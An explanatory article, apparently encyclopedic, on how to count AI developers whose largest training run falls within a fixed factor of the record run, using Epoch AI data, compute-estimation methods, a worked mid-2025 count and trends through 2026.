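# The Number of AI Developers Within a Fixed Factor of the Largest Training Run

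## Choosing a definition of "near the largest run"

The number of AI developers within a fixed factor of the largest training run measures how many organisations build AI models at or close to the largest scale yet attempted. A training run is the long computation that repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model does well on its training data or tasks. The size of the run, called its training compute, is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). People write these totals in powers of ten, so 5e25 FLOP means 5 × 10^25 operations. A factor of ten is an order of magnitude (OOM), and half an order of magnitude is a factor of about 3.2.

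Most of the public data come from the research institute Epoch AI, which in a May 2024 article estimated the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) at 3e23 FLOP, GPT-4 (March 2023) at 2e25 and Google's Gemini Ultra (December 2023) at 5e25. It estimated that training compute had recently grown four- to fivefold a year. At that pace any fixed compute threshold quickly becomes outdated, so people measure nearness against the leading run, the one with the most compute known at the date in question.

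The count is useful to anyone who wants developers to reach an agreement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who had signed a petition on pacing AI development: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Who "we" has to include depends on how many organisations could carry on without the others, and a pact among three firms is much easier to negotiate and check than one among fifteen. The count is also a rough measure of competition, which is why Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists a forecast of developer numbers as a useful next step. Regulators also need to know how much supervision they will have to do. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, warn that growth in the number of models above legal thresholds could strain governments'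 capacity to enforce their rules.

Both of those works count models, as nearly all published series do. One developer often has several models near the top, so there are usually fewer developers than models.

### The formula and what it leaves open

Write C*(t) for the compute of the leading run at date t, k for the chosen factor, and M(d, t) for the largest run that developer d has to its name by then. The within-factor count is:

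N(k, t) = the number of developers d for which M(d, t) ≥ C*(t) / k

At the end of 2023, the largest training run was Gemini Ultra, at 5e25 FLOP. With k = 10, a developer qualifies if it has at least one run of 5e24 FLOP or more. The developer of the largest run always qualifies, so the count is at least one.

The first choice is the factor k. Kumar and Manning use three bands, reaching 0.5, 1 and 1.5 orders of magnitude below the largest model to date, which correspond to k of about 3.2, 10 and 32. Among notable models (those that meet Epoch AI's criteria of citations, use, cost, performance or historical importance), the three bands held 5, 11 and 17 new models in 2023, and 4, 19 and 27 in 2021. Widening the band from 0.5 to 1 order of magnitude roughly doubled the count in 2023 but nearly quintupled it in 2021, so no fixed ratio converts a count at one k into a count at another.

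A tenth is a conventional threshold, but a reasonable one. The data are too imprecise for much smaller factors, since Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* claims accuracy only to within a factor of three even for its "confident" entries. A factor of ten also corresponds to a rough length of time. If leading runs grow four- to fivefold a year, they take about 17 to 20 months to grow tenfold, so k = 10 roughly counts the developers who have trained a model that would have matched the record a year and a half ago.

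The same arithmetic bears on whether to count all past runs or only those from the last year. If all past runs count, a developer that sets the record and then stops training stays in the tenfold count for those 17 to 20 months, until the bar rises past its old model. A twelve-month window would remove it a little earlier. The window matters a lot at k = 32 but hardly at all at k = 3.2, because the old record falls below the bar within about ten months. If the leading run stopped growing, old runs would stop dropping out, and only a window would remove developers that had left the field. Kumar and Manning count new models in each year, which suits a regulator asking how many releases it will have to handle. Counting all past runs seems better for showing who has been able to train at this scale.

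Developers also announce models before they finish them, and sometimes never release them. Epoch AI included Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, at a preliminary 5.2e25 FLOP, in its list of models above 10^25 FLOP while Meta was still training it. The largest run on that list is xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6e26 FLOP, so Meta is within a factor of ten only if Behemoth counts; Llama 3.1-405B, at 3.8e25, falls just short. Counting unreleased models can also raise the threshold for every other developer, because an unreleased run may be the largest. Public counts miss runs that developers keep secret. Epoch AI judged in its 2025 report that the largest models at a given time would probably be publicly known. The count relies heavily on that assumption, because it compares every developer with C*(t).

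Epoch AI's 2025 report counts distinct training runs, so it treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek produced by training V3 further, as one model. This choice doesn't affect a count of developers, because both models belong to DeepSeek. It is harder to decide how to count a firm that fine-tunes another firm's model. Epoch AI defines training compute in its database as pretraining plus fine-tuning, so on a literal reading, a firm that spent a little compute adapting another firm's record-sized model would seem to have trained at record scale itself. A developer count should instead credit the base run to the firm that carried it out, and credit the firm that adapted the model with only the compute it added. Guidelines for the EU AI Act, as Epoch AI's report describes them, treat a modified model as distinct once the modification takes more than a third of the original compute. If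 the original model was record-sized, a modification that large would by itself be within a factor of ten of the largest run.

The count also depends on which organisations are treated as one developer. The organisation field in Epoch AI's database can list several developers for one model, and it treats Google Brain, Google and Google DeepMind as separate organisations. Counting distinct names in that field can therefore count one company as three developers. In its May 2024 article, Epoch AI instead combined Google Brain, DeepMind, Google Research and Google into a single series. The parent company is surely the right unit for a treaty or a regulator. Joint models are harder to assign. Microsoft and Nvidia together built Megatron-Turing NLG, one of the largest models of its day, and crediting both assumes that each could have built it alone.

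### How Epoch AI has drawn the line

Epoch AI's first rule was statistical. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), the paper that gave rise to the database, called a model "large-scale" if the logarithm of its compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the mean for models published within two years of it. The 0.76 has no theoretical basis. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out by eye the models that seemed to belong to a separate, higher-compute trend, then chose the cutoff to reproduce their selection. This kind of rule depends on the small models as well as the largest. Adding a batch of small models to the database lowers the mean, which can make a middling model "large-scale".

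In May 2024 Epoch AI replaced this with a running top 10, which counted a model as frontier if it ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. Epoch AI preferred the new rule because it was simpler, less sensitive to outliers and to small models, and closer to its staff's intuitive sense of the frontier. On the same data, for 2010 to May 2024, frontier compute grew 5.3-fold a year under the top-10 rule and 3.7-fold under the old one.

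Epoch AI has since changed the 10 to a 5. It still used 10 on its dataset page of September 2025 and in its documentation, *Data on AI Models* (2025), with an access date of 19 June 2026. By 24 November 2026, its downloads page described the frontier file as the top 5, and its guide to the database's fields also used 5. The front page had 10 when Epoch AI was tracking over 3,500 models and 5 once it was tracking over 3,600, which narrows the date a little further. So the change came in the second half of 2026.

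On 2 May 2025, Epoch AI noted in its changelog that it had clarified the inclusion criterion for the frontier flag, but it gave no number. The next entry, from July 2025, concerns the scope of the documentation. Neither entry mentions the change in N from 10 to 5. A researcher who downloaded the frontier file in spring 2026 and again in December would have two different sets of models under the same name. Anyone who bases a developer count on that file should record N and the download date.

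The word "frontier" is sometimes used much more broadly than this. Under the top-5 rule, Epoch AI flags 138 models in a database of 3,731 that goes back to 1950. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain that also draws on Epoch AI's data, counts 164 "frontier models" for 2025 alone. It gives a developer-level concentration index of about 490 for that year. The index is the sum of squared percentage shares, so 490 is equivalent to about twenty developers of equal size, four times the maximum number that a top 5 can include.

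Epoch AI uses a separate rule for its projections. In the May 2025 report, a model is "near the frontier" if its training compute is over 10% of the largest run so far. This is the within-factor formula with k = 10, except that it counts notable models instead of developers.

Similarly worded rules can differ widely. Epoch AI's 2024 article describes an analysis by Lohn (2023) that defined frontier models as those "within 10%" of the previous record holder's compute. Read literally, this means at least 90% of the record, so k is about 1.1. If it loosely means at least a tenth of the record, k is 10. Epoch AI thought Lohn's rule was more sensitive to outliers than a top 10, and the same concern applies to any rule defined relative to the largest run. The standard example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017. According to an earlier analysis cited by Sevilla and colleagues, GPT-3,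 the largest model of 2020, needed only 1.5 times as much compute. Between those two runs, a within-factor rule would have compared every language model with a system that used most of its compute on simulated games. Epoch AI excluded AlphaGo Zero from its preferred growth estimate for frontier models, and someone counting developers has to decide whether to do the same.

### One event under three rules

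The rules differ most visibly when the leader increases its lead. In a hypothetical case, five developers, A to E, have each trained one model, using 10e25, 8e25, 5e25, 3e25 and 1.5e25 FLOP. A tenfold rule, a top-5 rule and an absolute threshold of 1e25 FLOP all give five models and five developers. Next, A trains a model with 40e25 FLOP, and then a newcomer, F, trains one with 4.5e25 FLOP.

| Rule | At the start | After A's new model | After F's arrival |
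|---|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of 10 | 5 models, 5 developers | 4 models, 3 developers | 5 models, 4 developers |
| Top 5 | 5 models, 5 developers | 5 models, 4 developers | 5 models, 4 developers |
| Above 1e25 FLOP | 5 models, 5 developers | 6 models, 5 developers | 7 models, 6 developers |

Under the tenfold rule, both numbers can change. D and E drop out when A's new model raises the threshold to 4e25, although they have lost nothing and may be training at the same pace. The fall from five to three is useful to someone asking how far the field trails the leader, but it misleads someone asking how many organisations could build a model of a given power.

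The top-5 rule always counts five models, so the number of developers can vary but never exceed five. F's arrival doesn't change the count, because F takes D's place. The rule also ignores how far each model is behind the leader. After A's new model, D still ranks fifth with less than a thirteenth of the leader's compute. Epoch AI's move from 10 to 5 halved the maximum number of developers its ranking could show, regardless of what was happening in the industry. The flag records a model's rank on its release date and does not expire, so counting the developers in the whole frontier file includes every developer that ever had a model in the top 5. Finding the number at a particular date requires rebuilding the ranking for that date.

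A model that passes an absolute threshold stays above it, however large later runs become. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP has 33 entries from 12 developers, and an entry will leave the list only if Epoch AI revises its estimate. The list is therefore a good record of how many developers have reached that scale, but it becomes a worse guide each year to how many are near the largest run. Lawmakers have still mostly chosen absolute thresholds, though a law can also tie its threshold to the largest run.

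Epoch AI has tested whether its choice of N matters for its main purpose, measuring growth. In an analysis of what drives the rise in training compute, it found no statistically significant difference in growth trends between N = 5, 10 and 15. A similar check in the 2024 article, covering a longer period, found growth rates between 5.15-fold and 5.44-fold a year for every N from 5 to 20.

The choice of N can affect a count of developers even when it barely affects the growth rate. A growth rate is the slope of a line through the models' compute over time. Including lower-ranked models moves the line down, but the slope stays the same if those models grow at the same pace as the ones above them. The slope also doesn't depend on who developed the models. A set of ten models gives the same slope whether it comes from one company or ten, but the developer count is one in the first case and ten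 in the second.

If the top 5 and top 20 models have grown at nearly the same rate since 2010, the gap between the largest models and the merely large ones has not changed much over the whole period. This is mild evidence against a strong long-run trend in how tightly models cluster near the top. Testing for such a trend among developers would require counting the developers named in the ranking at each N and each date.

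## Estimating compute and making the count

Counting developers requires an estimate of the compute used in each one's largest run, and many developers publish too little to determine it. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of its database documentation, describes several methods. Epoch AI uses the developer's own figure if there is one. Otherwise it prefers to calculate the number of operations from the model's size and training data or, failing that, to work from the number of chips and how long they ran. When it lacks those details too, it infers compute from the model's results on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models.

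### Operations, chips and costs

Even published figures need their units checked, because some papers report combined multiply-and-add steps, each of which Epoch AI counts as two FLOP. A reader who misses this can be off by a factor of two. Epoch AI also doesn't adjust for numerical precision, so it counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, although Nvidia lists the H100 chip's peak speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second in 8-bit format and 989 trillion in 16-bit.

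Counting operations is simple for a language model. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, making a prediction takes about two FLOP per parameter (one of the internal numbers that training adjusts): a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again. That makes six in total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

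If the model goes through its data more than once, the token count includes every pass. Meta's Llama Team (2024) reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* that the largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 405e9 × 15.6e12 ≈ 3.8e25 FLOP, the same as Meta's own figure. Meta may well have used the same formula, so the match is weaker evidence of the formula's accuracy than it looks. Nvidia's figure for training this model on one sequence is 2.17e16 FLOP. For a sequence of 8,192 tokens, that is about 9% more than the formula gives, probably because the formula omits the step in which the model compares tokens with one another.

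Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their parameters, so the formula should count only those active parameters. Counting all of them would make the estimate ten times too high for a model with ten times as many parameters in total as it uses per token.

Developers of closed models usually keep the number of parameters secret. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimated it by asking models 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity, on the theory that a model has to store such facts and can't work them out by reasoning. Across 93 open models of known size, the median error was a factor of 1.48, and the 90% prediction interval was about a factor of three either way. The method is more useful for ranking models by size than for estimating compute, because recall tracks a mixture-of-experts model's total parameters better than its active ones, and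 the compute formula uses the active ones. The number of training tokens also remains unknown. If that too were uncertain by a factor of three, and the errors were independent, the compute estimate would be uncertain by a factor of nearly five.

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the run achieves in practice. Llama 3.1 405B allows a check here too. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023), a survey that has since added newer models, lists 30.84 million H100-hours for it. Meta reported utilisation of 38–43%, and 41% for the main configuration on 16,384 chips:

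30.84e6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 989e12 FLOP/s × 0.41 ≈ 4.5e25 FLOP

This is nearly a fifth above Meta's figure. The operations that the formula leaves out would explain about half of the gap, and time lost to hardware failures might explain the rest. Epoch AI prefers counting operations because developers often don't report utilisation. At the typical utilisation of 30–50%, the same H100-hours would give between 3.3e25 and 5.5e25 FLOP.

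Sometimes the only evidence of a model's training compute is a remark about its cost. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, and Epoch AI used that to estimate its training compute at between 1.1e25 and 1.0e26 FLOP. The top of that range is about nine times the bottom, which is almost the factor of ten in the rule.

All these methods estimate compute for the final training run and leave out the experiments that led up to it. The omitted compute can be very large. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024. The final run of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 would have cost about $1.2 billion even at the top of Epoch AI's ranges for chips, days and prices. A within-factor count therefore compares single runs, so a developer that spends heavily on experiments can look smaller than it is.

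It's also unclear where one model's run ends and another's begins. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) raises the question of whether a smaller model's total should include the compute of a larger model that generated training data for it. This matters for a count of developers only if the two models come from different firms, because when one firm trains both, the larger run already determines whether it qualifies.

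### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

Models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks, so a model's score gives some indication of its training compute. Epoch AI collected scores for models whose compute it knew and fitted an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark. To estimate a closed model's compute, it used each curve to find the compute that matched the model's score, then took the median across benchmarks. Because training methods improve, a recent model needs less compute than an old one to reach the same score. Epoch AI therefore fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

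It tested the method by leaving out models of known compute and estimating them from the rest. The mean error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The largest error was for DeepSeek-V2, estimated at 4.6e24 FLOP against a true 1.0e24. Only two of the seven estimates were for a model above 10^25 FLOP, and both were for Llama 3.1 405B, so the evidence that the method works for the largest models comes from a single model. Its true compute was 3.8e25 FLOP, and the estimates were 2.6e25 when it was left out alone and 4.6e25 when smaller models from the same family were left out too.

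The method also works less well for newer models, which are the ones for which outsiders most need estimates. Epoch AI declined to use it for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because better training methods would make the model look larger than it was. It also excluded reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which do much of their computing while answering.

### How errors affect a tenfold cutoff

Epoch AI labels each record in its database by how far off it might be. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* lists Epoch's 90% intervals as a factor of three either way for "Confident" records, ten for "Likely" and about 30 for "Speculative". If a developer discloses that it used 30,000 H100s for 45 days, the estimate is Confident. An estimate from a detailed leak would be Likely, and a guess from models of similar ability would be Speculative. The label reflects the least certain of compute, parameters and dataset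 size, so a record with a reliable compute figure can still have a low-confidence label.

These intervals are wide compared with the cutoff, which is a factor of ten. Whether a developer qualifies depends on the ratio of its largest run to the leading run, so an error in either estimate changes the result. If both records are Confident, and the errors are independent and log-normal (symmetrical when measured as factors), the ratio is uncertain by a factor of about 4.7. A developer whose largest run is estimated at a fifth of the leader's, twice the cutoff, then has a 23% chance of actually being outside it. That chance rises to 33% if the developer's own record is only Likely, and to 38% if it is Speculative.

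Errors in the compute estimate for the largest run affect the count more than errors in other estimates, because they move the cutoff for every developer. When several runs are close in size and the estimates are noisy, the largest estimate is more likely than the others to be too high, which would make the cutoff too high and the count too low. An undisclosed larger run would have the opposite effect.

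### A count for mid-2025

Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP is enough for a full example. The list dates from about June 2025, so it leaves out xAI's Grok 4 and all later models.

To compile its data, Epoch AI went through all recent releases from seven companies that it knew had enough hardware: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. It looked for other developers on benchmark leaderboards, including two that focus on China, and among the most-downloaded models on the repository Hugging Face. This search could have missed a smaller developer that published neither scores nor weights.

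Of the 33 models, 25 have a numerical estimate. The ten largest of those are:

| Model | Developer | Estimated FLOP | Epoch AI's label | Times smaller than Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6e26 | High-precision | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5e26 | Speculative | 3.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4e25 | Low-precision | 7.2 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Meta | 5.2e25 | High-precision | 8.8 |
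| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 5.0e25 | Speculative | 9.2 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | 5.0e25 | Low-precision | 9.2 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | 3.8e25 | High-precision | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 3.8e25 | Low-precision | 12.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 3.6e25 | Low-precision | 12.8 |
| GLM-4-Plus | Zhipu AI | 3.6e25 | Low-precision | 12.8 |

With Grok-3 as the leading run, the tenfold cutoff is 4.6e25 FLOP. Six models pass, from five developers: xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. A top-10 rule would add Zhipu AI, for a total of six developers. The other six of the list's twelve developers are ByteDance, Mistral, Nvidia, Huawei, Inflection and Aramco.

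The eight models without a compute estimate don't affect the count of developers, because four are OpenAI's and four are Google's, and both companies already qualify through other models. Missing estimates can matter more in other counts. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, found 81 models with confirmed compute above 10^23 FLOP and another 86 that might exceed it, and Anthropic and Alibaba ranked higher once they included the unconfirmed models. A count that ignores models without estimates would favour developers that publish details.

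Epoch AI also named 22 models that it believed were trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, though it couldn't rule out that they used more. One of these would affect the tenfold count only if it used more than 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

Anyone updating the list should look for the model that took each developer the most compute to train, which may not be its newest. Epoch AI judged in September 2025 that GPT-4.5 very likely took more training compute than its successor, GPT-5. OpenAI had found that it could get better results by using more compute in the later stages of training a smaller model.

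### Changing the assumptions

The count of five depends heavily on a few choices and estimates. In each row below, everything not mentioned stays as in the first.

| Change | Cutoff (FLOP) | Developers that pass | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (factor of 10) | 4.6e25 | xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google | 5 |
| Factor of 3.2 | 1.4e26 | xAI, Anthropic | 2 |
| Factor of 32 | 1.4e25 | The first five, Zhipu AI, ByteDance, Mistral, Nvidia | 9 |
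| Released models only | 4.6e25 | xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | 4 |
| Runs from the past year only | 4.6e25 | xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, perhaps Google | 4 or 5 |
| GPT-4.5 at 5.6e26 | 5.6e25 | OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic | 3 |

Anthropic passes the 3.2-fold cutoff by about 4%, but its compute estimate is mostly educated guesswork. Epoch AI reasoned that Claude Opus 4 was larger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and put its training compute between 5e25 and 2e26 FLOP. The model would pass the tenfold cutoff anywhere in that range, so Anthropic is fairly secure in the count of five. It would fail the 3.2-fold cutoff over much of the range, which makes Anthropic about as likely as not to belong in the count of two.

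Whether Google is counted depends on how long a run stays in the count. Gemini 1.0 Ultra dates from December 2023, so a one-year window removes it. Google's best remaining candidate is Gemini 2.5 Pro, for which Epoch AI gave no numerical estimate. It argued only that the model was probably above 10^25 FLOP, given Google's hardware and the abilities of its earlier models. Leaving Google out for lack of an estimate would probably be a mistake, because Google trained a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023 and has had more hardware since, so it is unlikely to have fallen behind.

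The list's GPT-4.5 estimate looks too low. The list groups it with models whose compute Epoch AI inferred from benchmark scores. In its analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI instead worked from the hardware, because it had better evidence about the hardware used. It put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and the run at 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, the low ends of both ranges give 1.2e26 FLOP and the high ends give 5.6e26, with a geometric mean of about 2.6e26. Even the low figure is nearly twice the one in the list.

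If GPT-4.5 used 2.6e26 FLOP, OpenAI would still be one of five developers within a factor of ten of the largest run, and would become the third within a factor of 3.2. If it used 5.6e26 FLOP, GPT-4.5 would replace Grok-3 as the largest run and raise the tenfold cutoff above the best estimates for Meta and Google. A better estimate for OpenAI, which already qualified, would then remove both from the count.

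Grok-3's figure is also uncertain, and the count depends on it. Google passes the cutoff by only 9% and Meta by 13%, so both would drop out if Grok-3's true figure were above 5.2e26. If it were 3.6e26 or less, Zhipu AI would join. Epoch AI based its estimate partly on statements by xAI and its founder, Elon Musk. When it later scaled up Grok-3's figures to estimate Grok 4, Epoch AI called xAI's public statements "often vague" and arrived at 246 million H100-hours. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, that many hours would produce 3.5e26 FLOP. Epoch AI puts Grok 4 at about 5e26, which would require 57% utilisation, above its own typical range, unless xAI did some of the work in a faster 8-bit format. With Grok 4 at 5e26, the cutoff rises to 5e25, exactly the estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

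A rough calculation combines the errors for all the developers. It fixes Grok-3 at 4.6e26, uses the largest numerical estimate on the list for each other developer, and gives each of those estimates a 90% interval of a factor of three either way. If the errors are independent and log-normal, the expected count is about 4.6, and there is roughly a 90% chance that the true number is between three and six. This overstates how reliable the data are, since it treats Epoch AI's speculative estimates as good ones and the leading run's compute as certain.

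### Reporting a count

A reader can check and reuse a count if it comes with five things:

1. The definition: the factor, whether the figure refers to developers or models, and how it treats unreleased models, old runs and parent companies.
2. The date of the data, which may be earlier than the date of publication.
3. The leading run, with its estimated compute and the method behind the estimate.
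4. A range, found by repeating the count with other plausible values for the leading run and for the developers closest to the cutoff.
5. The names of the developers just inside and just outside, and of any whose largest run has no estimate.

For the mid-2025 list, the result might read: "In June 2025, five developers (plausibly three to six) had a known run within a factor of ten of Grok-3's estimated 4.6e26 FLOP. The count includes unreleased models and runs of any age. Meta and Google were barely inside the cutoff, and Zhipu AI was the closest outside it."

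## How the count has moved as the largest runs grew

The within-factor count rises when another developer trains a large enough model, and it falls when the leading run gets bigger. If the leading run grows g-fold a year, then after t years it is g^t times as large. A model that equalled the record on its release therefore drops out once g^t exceeds k, which gives:

time in the count = ln k / ln g years

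With k = 10 and g = 5, this is 2.30 / 1.61 ≈ 1.43 years, or about 17 months. A model that starts behind the record stays within the factor for less time, nine months if it has a third of the record's compute.

To stay in the count without a break, a developer has to train its next large model before its last one falls too far behind the record. Suppose a developer releases one model a year, and each matches the record of seven months earlier. Just before each release, its best model matches a record that is 19 months old. If the record grows fivefold a year, the developer would drop out of the count for about two months of every year. If the record grows fourfold a year, the developer would never drop out, because a model that matches a record up to 20 months old still counts.

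The record for training compute rises unevenly. It can stand for a year or more while more developers come within the fixed factor of it, and then one new run can drop several of them from the count at once.

### Observed counts since 2010

Kumar and Manning counted the new notable models in each year that came close to the largest model to date:

| New models | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
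| Within a factor of 3.2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Within a factor of 10 | 7 | 19 | 16 | 11 |
| Within a factor of 32 | 11 | 27 | 22 | 17 |
| Largest model of the year | GPT-3 | Not named | Minerva (Google) | Gemini Ultra |

The group closest to the record grew slightly, while the count within a factor of ten nearly tripled and then fell back. Most of that rise and fall came from models with between a tenth and a third of the record's compute, which went from 4 to 15, then to 11 and 6.

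The 2021 peak is partly due to timing. At the start of that year the record was still GPT-3's 3e23 FLOP, so a model needed only 3e22 to qualify. By the end of the year three models had passed 1e24, which put the cutoff above 1e23. Kumar and Manning found only nine models above 1e23 by then, so at most nine of the 19 would have qualified against the year-end record.

Compute was also less concentrated in the middle of the period. GPT-3 accounted for about 46% of the compute that Kumar and Manning recorded for models released in 2020. Minerva accounted for 15% in 2022, and Gemini Ultra for 37% in 2023. Of those three years, 2022 had the most developers within a factor of ten of the largest run, and the largest model's share was lowest that year.

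Kumar and Manning don't break their model counts down by developer, but it is possible to do so for the largest models. They found four above 1e25 FLOP by the end of 2023. Epoch AI's list has four from that year: GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection-2 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. OpenAI made two of them, so the four came from three developers.

Epoch AI's own series is much lower, with a median since 2010 of three models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run. The count grows about 11% a year, a trend that gives 11 models for 2030 and implies only four or five a year in 2020–2023, when Kumar and Manning's average was 13.

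Much of the difference probably comes from the periods covered. A median of three over the 15 years to 2024 means that at least eight of those years had three models or fewer, but four of the others could have had many more. Epoch AI calls the long-run trend weak and notes a rapid rise between 2019 and 2024, so its counts for those years may be well above its trend line.

Variants may explain some of the rest, since Epoch AI merges them with their base models and Kumar and Manning don't describe doing so. The choice of leading run matters less. Kumar and Manning removed the AlphaGo family as outliers, while Epoch AI doesn't say whether it did. Keeping AlphaGo Zero would have lowered the count between 2017 and 2020, when GPT-3 reached a similar scale, but made little difference afterwards.

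The number of notable models of all sizes has grown faster than the number near the top, at 18–20% a year. Models near the top have therefore become a smaller share of the total, even though their number has risen.

### The jump of February 2025

Gemini 1.0 Ultra had the largest training run on Epoch AI's list from December 2023 until xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025. The tenfold cutoff stayed at 5e24 FLOP for those 14 months, and more developers reached it.

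By early February 2025, eleven of the list's twelve developers had trained a model above 1e25 FLOP. The twelfth, Huawei, did so in April with Pangu Ultra. At least two other developers had trained models between 5e24 and 1e25 FLOP. Alibaba used 7.9e24 FLOP for Qwen-2.5 72B, and Epoch AI puts 01.AI's Yi Lightning just under 1e25. That makes at least 13 developers within a factor of ten of the largest run.

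Grok-3 raised the cutoff about ninefold, to 4.6e25 FLOP. On the day Grok-3 came out, only xAI and Google met the new cutoff. OpenAI rejoined the count later that month with GPT-4.5, Meta in April when it announced Llama 4 Behemoth, and Anthropic in May with Claude Opus 4.

| Date | Leading run | Tenfold cutoff (FLOP) | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0e25 | 5.0e24 | At least 3 |
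| Early February 2025 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0e25 | 5.0e24 | At least 13 |
| Grok-3's release | Grok-3, 4.6e26 | 4.6e25 | 2 |
| June 2025 | Grok-3, 4.6e26 | 4.6e25 | 5 |

Neither 13 nor 2 describes the industry in early 2025 well. The record rose ninefold over 14 months, or 6.7-fold a year, which is only somewhat faster than usual, so most of the jump was overdue growth. If the record had grown smoothly at fivefold a year, the cutoff in February 2025 would have been about 3.3e25, and six developers would have passed it: xAI, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Zhipu AI. Counting at several dates is much more reliable than counting once just before or just after a new record.

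The count also excluded DeepSeek, which many people would have ranked near the top. DeepSeek-R1 shook stock markets in January 2025, but Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives an estimate of 4e24 FLOP for the model, which is below even the old cutoff.

### The count in 2026

In September 2026, Epoch AI still named xAI's Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP, as the largest known training run. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so the largest publicly known run had again not grown for 14 months.

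Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites New York Times figures that put OpenAI's GPT-1 at 18 quintillion calculations and GPT-6 Astra at nearly an octillion, about 50 million times as many. The ratio implies roughly 9e26 FLOP for Astra.

The hardware is consistent with this. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Astra as the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. These were Nvidia's Blackwell chips, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s in computing power. If 100,000 of them ran for 90 days at 40% utilisation, they would have done about 8e26 FLOP in 16-bit format or 1.6e27 in 8-bit. OpenAI hasn't given the length of the run, so this estimate is only a plausibility check.

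A commenter on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* gave a slightly higher estimate for two other models, Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model code-named Spud. The commenter assumed that each company could give about 300 megawatts of chips to one run, and calculated that three months at 40% utilisation would produce 1.3e27 FLOP. The figure reflects what the companies could have done with their hardware, so it is weaker evidence than a figure for a particular run.

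These estimates change the documented count. With Grok 4 as the leading run, the cutoff is 5e25. xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic pass it easily, and Google and Meta are at about that level. With Astra at 9e26 or Mythos at 1.3e27 as the leading run, only xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic have numerical estimates above the cutoff. But the figure for Google is from 2023 and the one for Meta is from April 2025. To pass the Mythos cutoff of 1.3e26, Google would need to have trained a model only 2.6 times as large as Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and it almost certainly has. The real number in late 2026 is probably at least four, and five if Meta has trained anything much larger than Behemoth.

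The count now depends on guesses about Google, which is a bad sign for the method. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) noted that data on closed models had been limited since early 2025. As developers disclose less, public estimates increasingly reflect which developers once published enough to be measured.

Developers have also had reasons not to train the largest model they could. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a 1e27 FLOP run would need at least 200,000 of them for months. He thought using that many "would be pretty irresponsible", since OpenAI also needed chips for experiments and for serving users. Training models to reason offered similar gains for far less compute, and GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. A developer that has not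 done a new record-sized run may therefore have had better uses for its chips.

An earlier forecast put the first 1e27 FLOP pretraining run no sooner than 2027. Estimates for 2026 are at or near that level, partly because of growth in hardware. The 100,000 Blackwell chips behind Astra are equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, roughly a seventh of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

Some runs may never become public. OpenAI first gave Astra to a limited number of organisations, and *Keeping up with the GPTs* says leading developers might reserve their strongest models for themselves or selected customers, which would make it harder for rivals to train on the outputs. A secret run larger than any public one would make the true count lower than the public count, while a secret run by a developer that seems to have fallen behind would make it higher.

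### Chip capacity as a second measure

Outsiders can estimate how many chips a developer uses even when the developer publishes nothing about its models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five developers. It converts their chips to H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100s that would have the same combined peak speed in 8-bit format.

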